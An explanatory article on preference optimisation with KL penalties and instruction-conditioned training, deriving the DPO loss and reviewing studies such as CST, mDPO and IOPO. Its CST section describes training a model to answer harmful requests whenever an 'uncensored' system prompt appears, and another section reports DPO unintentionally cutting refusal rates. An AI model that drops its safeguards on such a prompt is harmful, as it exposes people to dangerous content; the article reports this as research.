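# Instruction-conditioned preference optimisation and the KL penalty against a reference model

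## What are preference optimisation, a reference model and a KL penalty?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better answer. Training shifts the model's probabilities towards the better answer and away from the worse one. Developers use it after a model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more helpful or safer. This usually produces a model with one settled manner of answering. A newer aim is to train a model that changes its manner according to a written alignment instruction in the system prompt (the text that a deployer places before the user's message).

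*A Framework for Switchable LLM Alignment via CITA* (Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this aim with one request given under two different instructions. A user complains about a troublesome neighbour and asks how to intimidate him physically. The strict instruction warns that the request may involve violence and tells the model to refuse if there is any risk. The permissive instruction tells it to consider whether the user might have legitimate educational or informational needs. A model trained with the paper's method, CITA (Contrastive Instruction-Tuned Alignment), refuses under the strict instruction. Under the permissive one, it suggests a calm conversation, a mediator or legal advice, and warns that intimidation could have serious consequences. The instruction changes how the model responds, though the model does not help with the intimidation in either case.

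How can training on preference pairs produce such a switch? Wanaskar and colleagues hold that the switch lasts only if training also includes an explicit penalty, a "KL anchor", for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Judging that claim requires knowing what the penalty measures and how much of it ordinary preference training already contains.

### From written answers to preference pairs

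A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model is called a *policy* because it gives a distribution π(y | x) over answers y for each input x. When there is an alignment instruction, x includes both the instruction and the user's request. Long answers have very small probabilities, so the formulas below use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

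After training a model on a very large amount of text, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or another model must write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers then train the model to make those answers more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A rater who could not write the ideal reply may still pick the better of two.

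A preference pair consists of an input x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The answers can come from the model in training or from a fixed dataset, and people or other AI systems can choose between them. The *reference model*, π_ref, is normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model and provides a fixed point for measuring change during training.

To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends on the gap between two rewards:

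P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Comparisons therefore show which answer is better but not whether either is good, as Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Zhao also treats the preference model as a convenience. Real labels reflect fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement about values, and the formula reduces all of this to one number and some noise.

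In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then train the policy to get a high reward, with a KL divergence penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### KL divergence in two directions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q over the same answers,

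KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over samples from p. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, which matters a good deal here.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, a refusal and some help. The reference model gives each half of the time. Training then produces a policy that refuses 90% of the time. The two directions come to:

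KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

The difference is modest so far. It grows as the policy gives up helping altogether.

| Policy: refuse / help | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.693 | infinite |

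KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the *reverse* direction, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the *forward* direction. The reverse direction averages over the policy's own answers, so an answer the policy never gives adds nothing. A policy that never helps therefore has a finite divergence of log 2, or about 0.693. The forward direction averages over the reference model's answers. Half of these are help, and their log-ratio grows without limit as the policy's probability of helping approaches zero.

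The reverse divergence becomes large in the opposite situation, when the policy often gives an answer that the reference almost never gives. If the reference helps one time in a thousand and the policy helps half the time, the reverse divergence is 2.76 and the forward divergence is only 0.69.

RLHF uses the reverse KL divergence, as does the anchor in Wanaskar and colleagues' objective. Supervised training instead amounts to minimising the forward divergence, from the distribution of the training data to the model, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

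### The KL-regularised objective and its solution

The RLHF objective for a given input x is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where the average E runs over the policy's own answers and β > 0 sets the price of drift.

Korbak and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the best policy puts all of its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on several answers if they tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward function would not change this, because any probability on a lower-reward answer reduces the average reward. Rafailov and colleagues give another reason for the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, so the policy should keep producing similar answers.

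With the penalty in place the best policy has an exact formula. Define

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the normalising constant, is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms of this definition gives an expression for r(x, y). Substituting that expression into the objective and collecting terms leaves

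β log Z(x) − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_r(· | x)).

The policy π appears only in the divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The maximum is therefore at π = π_r.

The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose again that the reference refuses half of the time, and that refusing earns a reward of 1 and helping earns 0. With β = 1, the best policy refuses 73% of the time. With β = 10, it refuses 52.5% of the time, which is close to the reference's 50%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for refusing is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the policy helps in only about five cases in 100,000.

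The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends only on its reward. A KL penalty therefore preserves variety in the sense that answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model. If the reference model produces one wording of a refusal three times as often as another, and both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at three to one. An answer that is a million times less probable than another under the reference model becomes equally probable only with a reward advantage of 13.8β. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

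The formula holds for an idealised policy that can represent any distribution over answers. Nobody can list every possible answer to compute Z(x), so RLHF approximates the optimum by trial and error. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples answers, scores each one, subtracts β times its log-ratio from the score, and adjusts the network.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

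Rafailov and colleagues developed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips both the reward model and the sampling. The solution gives the best policy for each reward, and DPO rearranges it to find, for any policy, a reward under which that policy is best. The derivation takes five steps.

1. Take the logarithm of the solution:
 log π_r(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

2. Solve for the reward:
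 r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

3. Subtract the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:
 r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log [π_r(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_r(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)].

4. Put this gap into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs nothing else:
 P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(the gap in step 3).

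5. Replace the unknown π_r with the network in training, π_θ, and minimise the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed labels:
 L_DPO = −E log σ(β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

The cancellation in step 3 makes the method practical because it removes Z(x), the one quantity nobody could compute. Z(x) depends on the input but not on the answer, so it cancels only if both answers belong to the same input. In instruction-conditioned training, that means the same request under the same alignment instruction.

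Each logarithm of a quotient in the loss is a *log-ratio*, which measures how much more probable an answer is under the policy than under the reference. The expression inside σ is the *reward margin*. When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose the reference gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and training moves these to −39 and −41. The log-ratios are +1 and −3, which differ by 4. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.513. The loss depends only on how much training has changed the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, so it doesn't matter that the reference ranked the rejected answer higher.

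An update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Its strength is β times σ(−margin), so wrongly ordered pairs have the most influence, and correctly ordered pairs with a wide margin have almost none.

β sets the strength of the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, but in the DPO loss it converts changes in log-probability into confidence about a preference. To fit a preference that raters express 90% of the time, the margin must reach 2.2. The two log-ratios must then differ by 22 with β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, but by only 4.4 with β = 0.5, their setting for summarisation. As in RLHF, a smaller β therefore goes with a larger movement away from the reference.

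The final DPO loss has no separate KL term. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) explain that the reference model appears in the loss because of the KL penalty in the original objective, and Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as optimising that objective implicitly. The implicit constraint is limited because the loss uses only the two answers in each pair. CITA adds an explicit KL penalty with its own weight, λ.

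### What "collapse" can mean

The argument for the anchor is that it prevents collapse, but the literature uses that word loosely. Wanaskar and colleagues use it for a model that settles into a single regime, but they also write of mode collapse, margin collapse and verbosity collapse. These terms cover at least three different failures, and each needs its own test.

*Collapse across instructions* means that the model behaves the same way whatever the alignment instruction is. One can detect it by comparing the model's answers to the same request under different instructions.

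*Loss of variety* refers to a model's answers to a single input. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it as a policy concentrating on a small set of high-reward answers while suppressing equally valid ones. Many papers call this mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses that term only when a model's outputs resemble one another more than the target's do, and finds that some models are instead too diverse.

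A model can have one of these failures without the other. A model that always refuses under the strict instruction and always helps under the permissive one, each time in identical words, follows the instructions perfectly but has no variety in its responses to either. A model that refuses or helps with equal probability under both instructions keeps both answers but ignores the instruction. If the reference model behaves the same way, this second model's KL divergence from it is exactly zero. Korbak and colleagues argue that a KL penalty stops a policy from shrinking to one answer, but this does not show that the penalty keeps the model's behaviour under one instruction distinct from its behaviour under another.

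In real models the two failures tend to appear together. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) examined three model families and found that current post-training (the stages after the initial training on text) can reduce both the range of valid answers a model covers and its in-context steerability, the ability to use information in the prompt to override its prior tendencies. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) also treats concentrated default behaviour and lost steerability as distinct effects, and reports that stronger training pressure reduces steerability more. These results make collapse across instructions plausible, but they don't measure it directly, because steerability is broader than obedience to an alignment instruction.

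Training can also degrade the text itself, or lower the probability of the answers it was meant to promote. Rafailov and colleagues tried a crude objective that raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones, with no reference model and no weighting. The resulting model, asked to summarise Reddit posts, wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. They attribute this to lowering the probability of rejected answers without constraint.

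Much of what goes wrong in the neighbour example is also degenerate text. Wanaskar and colleagues show the answers of rival methods beside CITA's. Their DPO model repeats its refusal under the strict instruction and repeats part of the instruction itself under the permissive one. Their PPO model restates the user's complaint over and over in one case and drifts into violence in the other. The answers are bad, but DPO's two differ from each other, so the example doesn't show a model stuck in a single behaviour. It is also a single prompt, picked as an illustration.

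A related but less noticeable problem than degenerate text is *likelihood displacement*, in which the chosen answer becomes less probable during training. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. In the numerical example above, training could have moved the log-probabilities to −45 and −47 instead of −39 and −41. The log-ratios would be −5 and −9, which still differ by 4, so the loss would still be 0.513, but the chosen answer would be about 150 times less probable than before training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a general tendency of DPO to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero.

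*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines where the lost probability goes. The researchers trained three small models with DPO on one prompt at a time, using single-token answers. The probability of the chosen token fell at some point in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. They call the displacement benign when the probability moves to answers of similar meaning. But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute the displacement to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly. Filtering out these pairs prevented the fall in refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

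During displacement, the loss can still fall and the reward margin can still rise as expected, and the text can remain fluent. Detecting displacement therefore requires tracking the log-probability of the chosen answers separately from the margin.

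## Why can a preference-trained model ignore its instruction?

The loss can also fall even if the model never uses its alignment instruction. Including the instruction I in the input makes it available to the network, but the training pairs determine whether the network learns to rely on it.

### When the same answer always wins

Suppose the dataset contains the request about the troublesome neighbour under both the strict and the permissive instruction, and raters prefer the refusal a to the helpful answer b each time. A policy can fit both pairs by making a more probable relative to b whatever the instruction. If its margin for a over b is m in both cases, its loss on each pair is −log σ(m), which falls towards zero as m grows. Using the instruction could not lower the loss further, so training does not favour policies that use it.

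A model can also learn to ignore its instruction when the preferred behaviour varies across the dataset. If the strict instruction appears only with dangerous requests and the permissive one only with harmless requests, the request alone determines whether refusal is preferred.

Ordinary preference data may do little to train a model to use even the request. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a decoder, a model trained to recover the prompt from an answer. Its accuracy at telling chosen answers from rejected ones stayed near 50%, or chance, however much data it was trained on. This may be because both answers in a typical pair fit the prompt about equally well and the preference depends on other qualities. Some of these qualities are visible in the answer alone. In experiments from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and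 language models acting as judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%.

### What flipped pairs change

A flipped pair reverses the preference between the same two answers when the instruction changes. Raters now prefer the refusal a under the strict instruction and the helpful answer b under the permissive one. A policy that is blind to I still has a single margin m for a over b. It therefore has a margin of m on the strict pair and −m on the permissive pair, and its summed loss is

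−log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + log(1 + eᵐ) = log(2 + eᵐ + e⁻ᵐ).

The sum eᵐ + e⁻ᵐ is at least 2, with equality only at m = 0. The summed loss is therefore at least log 4, an average of log 2 ≈ 0.693 per pair. A policy that ignores I reaches this minimum only by expressing no preference, and getting below it requires using I.

| Margin for refusing: strict / permissive | Loss on strict pair | Loss on permissive pair | Average |
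|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 / 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 1.127 |
| 2 / −2 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

A few flipped pairs in a large one-sided dataset create only a weak incentive to use the instruction, because a policy that ignores it can still reach a low average loss. If a fraction p of the pairs for a request favours refusing, the best margin for such a policy is log[p/(1 − p)], and its lowest average loss is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This loss is 0.693 for an even split, 0.325 when 90% of the pairs favour refusing, and 0.056 when 99% do.

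The derivation assumes that the reference model's log-odds between the two answers are the same under both instructions. DPO margins measure change from the reference, so the lower bound of 0.693 on the average loss applies to any policy whose log-odds have changed by the same amount under both instructions. If the reference already follows the instructions, training still starts at a loss of 0.693, and the loss would rise if the policy came to ignore them. For example, suppose that β = 0.1 and the reference's log-odds favour the instructed answer by 10 under each instruction. A policy that lost this distinction would have an average loss of at least 1.313. DPO on balanced flipped pairs therefore already penalises losing the distinction on those pairs, without a separate KL anchor.

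A loss below 0.693 doesn't guarantee a switch in behaviour, even on the training pairs. Suppose the reference model's log-odds of refusing rather than helping are 20 under both instructions, and training moves them to 25 under the strict instruction and 15 under the permissive one. With β = 0.1, both margins are 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. The instruction now affects the policy's log-odds, but under the permissive instruction the refusal is still about three million times more probable than the helpful answer. To make the two answers equally probable there, training would have to move the log-odds by 20, which gives a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127.

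The argument also doesn't show that the use of I generalises. A network could memorise which answer goes with which training input, or react to a single word that appears in every strict instruction. Testing it on new requests and newly worded instructions would expose such shortcuts. The 0.693 threshold is useful in these tests too, since a loss below it on unseen flipped pairs is evidence of a more general rule.

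### DPO that neglected the image

Models that take both images and text are a well-documented case of a neglected input. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained one such model, the small Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, then repeated the training with every image removed from the preference data. On MMHalBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model invents things about an image, the version trained without images scored about the same as ordinary DPO, or slightly better.

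The result shows that the images added nothing measurable to preference training. The trained model may still have used images, because Bunny had already learned from millions of image–text examples. But Wang and colleagues found that their DPO model often accepted a question's false claims about an image, or guessed an answer without using the image. More preference data did not help DPO in their tests.

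Their remedy, mDPO, adds a loss term that holds the answer fixed and changes the image. For a question q, an original image v⁺ and a degraded copy v⁻, the term is

−log σ(β log [π_θ(y⁺ | v⁺, q) / π_ref(y⁺ | v⁺, q)] − β log [π_θ(y⁺ | v⁻, q) / π_ref(y⁺ | v⁻, q)]).

If the log-ratio of the chosen answer is the same for both images, the expression inside σ is zero and the loss stays at 0.693. The model can lower the loss only by making the answer depend on the image.

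The method also has an "anchored" term, which pushes the chosen answer's probability above its value under the reference model. This is a remedy for likelihood displacement and, despite its name, not a KL anchor. Wang and colleagues removed each term in turn, with GPT-4 grading the answers from zero to six:

| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHalBench score | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
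| No preference training | 2.11 | 58% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| DPO with the anchored term | 2.36 | 53% |
| DPO with the image contrast | 2.50 | 48% |
| mDPO (both terms) | 2.96 | 42% |

The image contrast helps more than the anchored term, as Wang and colleagues stress. Alone, the contrast adds 0.22 points to the DPO score and the anchored term adds 0.08. Together they add 0.68, so the contrast doesn't explain the whole gain. The clearest sign that the model now uses the image is that its score on false-premise questions rose from 1.50 under DPO to 4.17. Gains were smaller on a larger model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, whose overall score rose from 2.14 to 2.39.

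The choice of degraded image also mattered. Wang and colleagues got their best result by cropping the original with a setting of 0–20%. Using an unrelated random image lowered the score from 2.96 to 2.81, which they attribute to the image being too easy to recognise as wrong. Similarly, two crudely different instructions might teach a model to recognise only those two texts.

The mathematics of the image case carries over to instructions, because DPO can fit its preference pairs while ignoring part of the input, whether that part is an image or an instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO may ignore other input components too. The likelihood of neglect could differ, however. An alignment instruction is text, and most chat models have already been trained to follow textual instructions, whereas a vision component feeds the image into a language model that can often guess an answer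 from the question alone. The contrasting inputs also differ, since a cropped image is a poorer version of the original, while a permissive instruction is as valid as a strict one and calls for a different answer.

The image contrast compares one answer under two inputs, so the normalising term β log Z(x) does not cancel, and the mDPO loss omits it. Flipped pairs keep the input fixed within each comparison, so the term cancels.

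### Reward models that rank answers without the prompt

Separate reward models usually train on the same kind of comparison, so they can take the same shortcut. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that different examples in a preference dataset usually contain different answers. A reward model can therefore widen the gap between the rewards for each chosen and rejected answer while ignoring the prompts. They tested QRM-Llama3-8B on two of the datasets used to train it, keeping each pair of answers but replacing its prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The reward gaps still centred on their original values.

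To measure the effect, Mao and colleagues split each reward gap into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part is the amount to subtract so that the remaining gap, averaged over prompts, gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. It is the whole gap if the model ignores prompts, and zero if the model reverses its preference by an equal amount on a balanced flipped pair.

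They also trained a reward model on something very close to flipped pairs. They took a random half of the examples in a public dataset of human preferences and added a reversed copy of each. If raters had preferred the longer answer, the copy's prompt asked for a response "as short as possible" and its label favoured the shorter one. If raters had preferred the shorter answer, the copy asked for a long response. The base model was LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, and they measured accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

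Training on the original data alone gave an average accuracy of 52.0%. Adding the reversed copies cut it to 46.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The prompt-free part came to dominate the reward gap, and it favoured the answers that raters had originally rejected. Mao and colleagues explain that the reversed pairs are easier to learn than the original preferences because length alone decides which answer is preferred. Their method, which prioritises examples with a small prompt-free gap, raised accuracy to 51.6%.

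The 0.693 argument gives the lowest loss that a blind model can reach, but this experiment suggests that ordinary training may never find the better solution, which uses the instruction. The experiment is small, though, and all three accuracies are close to chance. In addition, RewardBench measures general preferences, so the scores do not show how often the model obeyed the requests for long or short answers.

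Removing the question can have little effect on how well a reward model selects solutions to mathematics problems. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested models that estimate whether a solution is correct, rather than models trained on preference pairs. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the best. The average score across four benchmarks was 66.5 when the reward model was given the question, 66.1 when it was not, and 64.4 without any selection. The loss may have been so small because a worked solution often reveals much of its question.

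Giving the reward models the wrong question did more harm than giving them none. In a test where they selected from eight solutions written by a weaker language model, selection raised the average from 24.8 to 35.2 with the right question and to 32.2 with no question. When questions were shuffled between problems, the average was 24.0, slightly worse than without selection. The reward models could evidently detect a mismatch between question and solution, even though they could often manage without the question.

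More recent evidence also counts against the claim that reward models ignore the prompt entirely. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored answers under their own prompt and under four random others. In the models they compared, the answer's own prompt gave the highest score 94% to 97% of the time, against 20% by chance. This is compatible with the findings of Mao and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. A wrong prompt can lower the scores of both answers by a similar amount, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that tests based on the gap between rewards cancel any such shared shift.

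Whether a policy switches between two answers depends on the difference between their probabilities. Both probabilities may change a great deal with the alignment instruction while their order stays the same. A test of switching therefore has to compare the same two answers under opposing instructions, because a change in one answer's probability is not enough to show a switch.

### Steerability after post-training

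The finding that reward models neglect the prompt is only indirect evidence that finished chat models respond less to context. *Spectrum Tuning* tests this more directly by comparing the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks from more than 40 data sources. In a typical task, the model reads a description and several of one person's survey answers, then predicts that person's next answer. To do well, the model must adapt its expectations to that person.

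On tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, with no significant change in most of the rest. On free-text tasks, the instruction-tuned models assigned lower probability to the true answers in 117 of 144 comparisons and higher probability in 2. The researchers tried three prompt formats for the instruction-tuned models and reported the best, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain these declines.

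General ability did not decline in the same way. On eight ordinary capability tests, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 cases and lowered it in 2. The researchers do not settle on a cause, but they suggest that post-training may create strong prior tendencies that examples in the prompt cannot easily override, or that it may focus too heavily on tasks with one right answer.

Some of the damage is overconfidence rather than wrong predictions. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the pretrained Gemma model was right 42.1% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 40.4%. But the average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, because the tuned model gave very low probabilities to many of the answers people actually chose.

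This evidence is only indirectly relevant to alignment instructions. Inferring a person's views from examples is different from obeying an explicit order to be strict or permissive, and chat models may be better at obeying such orders. The comparison also covers each developer's whole post-training process, so it is not enough to establish that preference optimisation is the cause.

The loss of steerability appears to be reversible. The paper's training method, also called Spectrum Tuning, is supervised fine-tuning on sequences of examples from many such tasks, with no KL penalty. The researchers normally apply it to pretrained models, but they also applied it to the instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models' average loss on multiple-choice tasks fell from 2.62 to 1.08, on a scale where 1.00 is the loss of pretrained models given the same training.

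## How can training make the instruction decide which answer is preferred?

Flipped pairs take away the shortcut of always preferring the same answer, and the cheapest way to get them is to reverse preference data that already exists. Researchers have also tried changing the instruction while the answer stays the same, putting target scores in the prompt, and training on thousands of written policies. All of these methods fit one notation. A training example is (I, X, y⁺, y⁻): an alignment instruction, a user's request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Write

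h(y | I, X) = β log [π_θ(y | I, X) / π_ref(y | I, X)]

for an answer's log-ratio multiplied by β. The DPO loss on one example is then −log σ(h(y⁺ | I, X) − h(y⁻ | I, X)).

### Turning a raw pair into a flipped pair

*Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) builds flipped pairs from ordinary safety data. A language model answers a request, then criticises the answer and rewrites it to be harmless. Standard DPO would train on the rewrite as chosen and the original as rejected. Configurable Safety Tuning (CST) adds a system prompt asking for safe answers to that pair, then makes a copy with the opposite system prompt and the preference reversed.

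Take the request X about intimidating a neighbour. Let a be a refusal and b an answer that explains how to frighten him. The raw pair is (X, a, b), with a chosen. Let I_s tell the model to be a harmless assistant, and let I_u be Gallego's opposite prompt, "You are an uncensored AI assistant". The flipped pair consists of two training examples:

(I_s, X, a, b) and (I_u, X, b, a).

They yield two loss terms:

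L_s = −log σ(h(a | I_s, X) − h(b | I_s, X))

L_u = −log σ(h(b | I_u, X) − h(a | I_u, X))

Suppose that β = 0.1 and that training has moved the log-probabilities as follows.

| Instruction and answer | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, refusal a | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Safe, harmful answer b | −50 | −58 | −8 |
| Uncensored, refusal a | −43 | −51 | −8 |
| Uncensored, harmful answer b | −49 | −45 | +4 |

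The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1.0 under the safe instruction and 0.1 × (4 + 8) = 1.2 under the uncensored one, which gives losses of 0.313 and 0.263. The reference model assigned the refusal a higher log-probability than the harmful answer under both instructions, by 8 under the safe one and 6 under the uncensored one. The policy assigns the refusal a log-probability 18 higher under the safe instruction, but assigns the harmful answer one 6 higher under the uncensored instruction, so the preferred answer changes with the instruction.

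The second example makes the preferred answer depend on the instruction. Without it, training could make the refusal more probable under the uncensored prompt too, and the loss would not penalise that.

Something similar happened in Gallego's baseline, which used DPO on the same answers but with only the safe system prompt. He tested two open-weight chat models on requests for harmful content, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply obeyed the system prompt.

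| Model and training | Obeys safe prompt | Obeys uncensored prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| with DPO, safe prompt only | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| with CST | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR-Instruct-10.7B, untrained | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| with DPO, safe prompt only | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| with CST | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The DPO models come very close to collapse across instructions, refusing regardless of the system prompt. Before training, both models had adapted to the system prompt fairly well. Adding the reversed copies to the training data prevented the problem without changing the answers or the loss function.

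Gallego also mixed in training examples in which the model is asked to reply either as an honest assistant or as a described persona. Averaged over the four kinds of system prompt, CST scored 0.98 on OpenHermes and 0.96 on SOLAR, compared with 0.74 and 0.72 for DPO. OpenHermes's average over four standard benchmarks of general ability rose from 66.2 to 68.6, mostly because its score improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 63.6 to 62.4. SOLAR's benchmark average barely changed.

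The safety test used one fixed wording for each instruction, so a model that had only learned to react to the word "uncensored" could have gotten the same scores. A perfect score in the second column means the model answers every harmful request in the test when told to. This behaviour is intended, but it makes the model less safe.

### From an on–off switch to a scale

CST offers only two settings. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) extends the idea to degrees of a quality. The method starts with a rubric, a written scoring guide, such as one that rewards fragmented and illogical prose. A stronger "teacher" model writes one answer aimed at an extremely high score on the rubric and another aimed at a low score. The teacher also condenses each target into a system prompt of two or three sentences. Each pair of answers then gives two examples,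 (I₁, X, y₁, y₂) and (I₂, X, y₂, y₁), and training uses ordinary DPO.

The dataset is small, with 900 examples covering four rubrics and three target levels. Gallego trained five models of 4 to 24 billion parameters for one pass over the data, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the answers from 0 to 100. The share of answers scoring in the band specified by the system prompt rose for every model, from a range of 0.52–0.68 to 0.76–0.83.

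Even before training, most of the models gave answers whose judged scores tended to rise with the requested level. The rank correlation between requested level and judged score rose from 0.90 to 0.93 with training for Qwen3-4B, and from 0.92 to 0.93 for Phi-4-14B. Training mainly made the differences between levels large enough. Because the comparison is with untrained models, it doesn't show how much the flipping contributed beyond exposure to the teacher's writing. The test also reused the system prompts from training, so it doesn't show whether the control extends to new instructions.

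### Contrasting two instructions for the same answer

A flipped pair consists of two comparisons, each between two answers under one instruction. Training can also compare two instructions by which one a given answer fits. *IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of comparison in a method called Input-Output Preference Optimization. Its instructions are lists of constraints on an answer, such as its tone, length and format, so I stands for the constraints and X for the task.

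They start with constraints I₁ and an answer y₁ that satisfies them. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a large open-weight model, adds, deletes or revises constraints until y₁ no longer complies, which gives I₂. It then writes an answer y₂ for I₂, and the researchers keep y₂ only if the model gives it full marks. The loss asks the two matched combinations to have a higher total reward than the two mismatched ones. Written out, it simplifies to

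L_IOPO = −log σ(m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ = h(y₁ | I₁, X) − h(y₂ | I₁, X) and m₂ = h(y₂ | I₂, X) − h(y₁ | I₂, X).

These are the two margins of a flipped pair. The same four terms can also be grouped by answer, as [h(y₁ | I₁, X) − h(y₁ | I₂, X)] + [h(y₂ | I₂, X) − h(y₂ | I₁, X)], where each bracket compares the same answer under the two instructions. The matched and mismatched groups each contain both instructions once, so the normalising terms cancel, unlike in mDPO's image contrast.

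Ordinary DPO on the flipped pair gives −log σ(m₁) − log σ(m₂) instead. The difference matters when the two margins are unequal.

| m₁ / m₂ | DPO on the flipped pair (sum) | IOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| 2 / −2 | 2.254 | 0.693 |
| 2 / 2 | 0.254 | 0.018 |
| 5 / −1 | 1.320 | 0.018 |

A policy that prefers y₁ equally under both instructions has margins such as 2 and −2. IOPO's loss doesn't depend on the size of that general preference, and it falls below 0.693 only if the instruction changes the odds in the right direction. In the last row, the first margin is so large that IOPO makes almost no further correction, even though the policy has moved the wrong way under I₂. DPO would keep correcting the second example. This is a real drawback for IOPO when the policy has to follow both instructions.

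Zhang and colleagues trained two models and tested them on TRACE, their own benchmark, where an answer counts only if it satisfies every constraint. They also used three outside benchmarks, including IFEval, where a program can check whether an answer follows the instructions.

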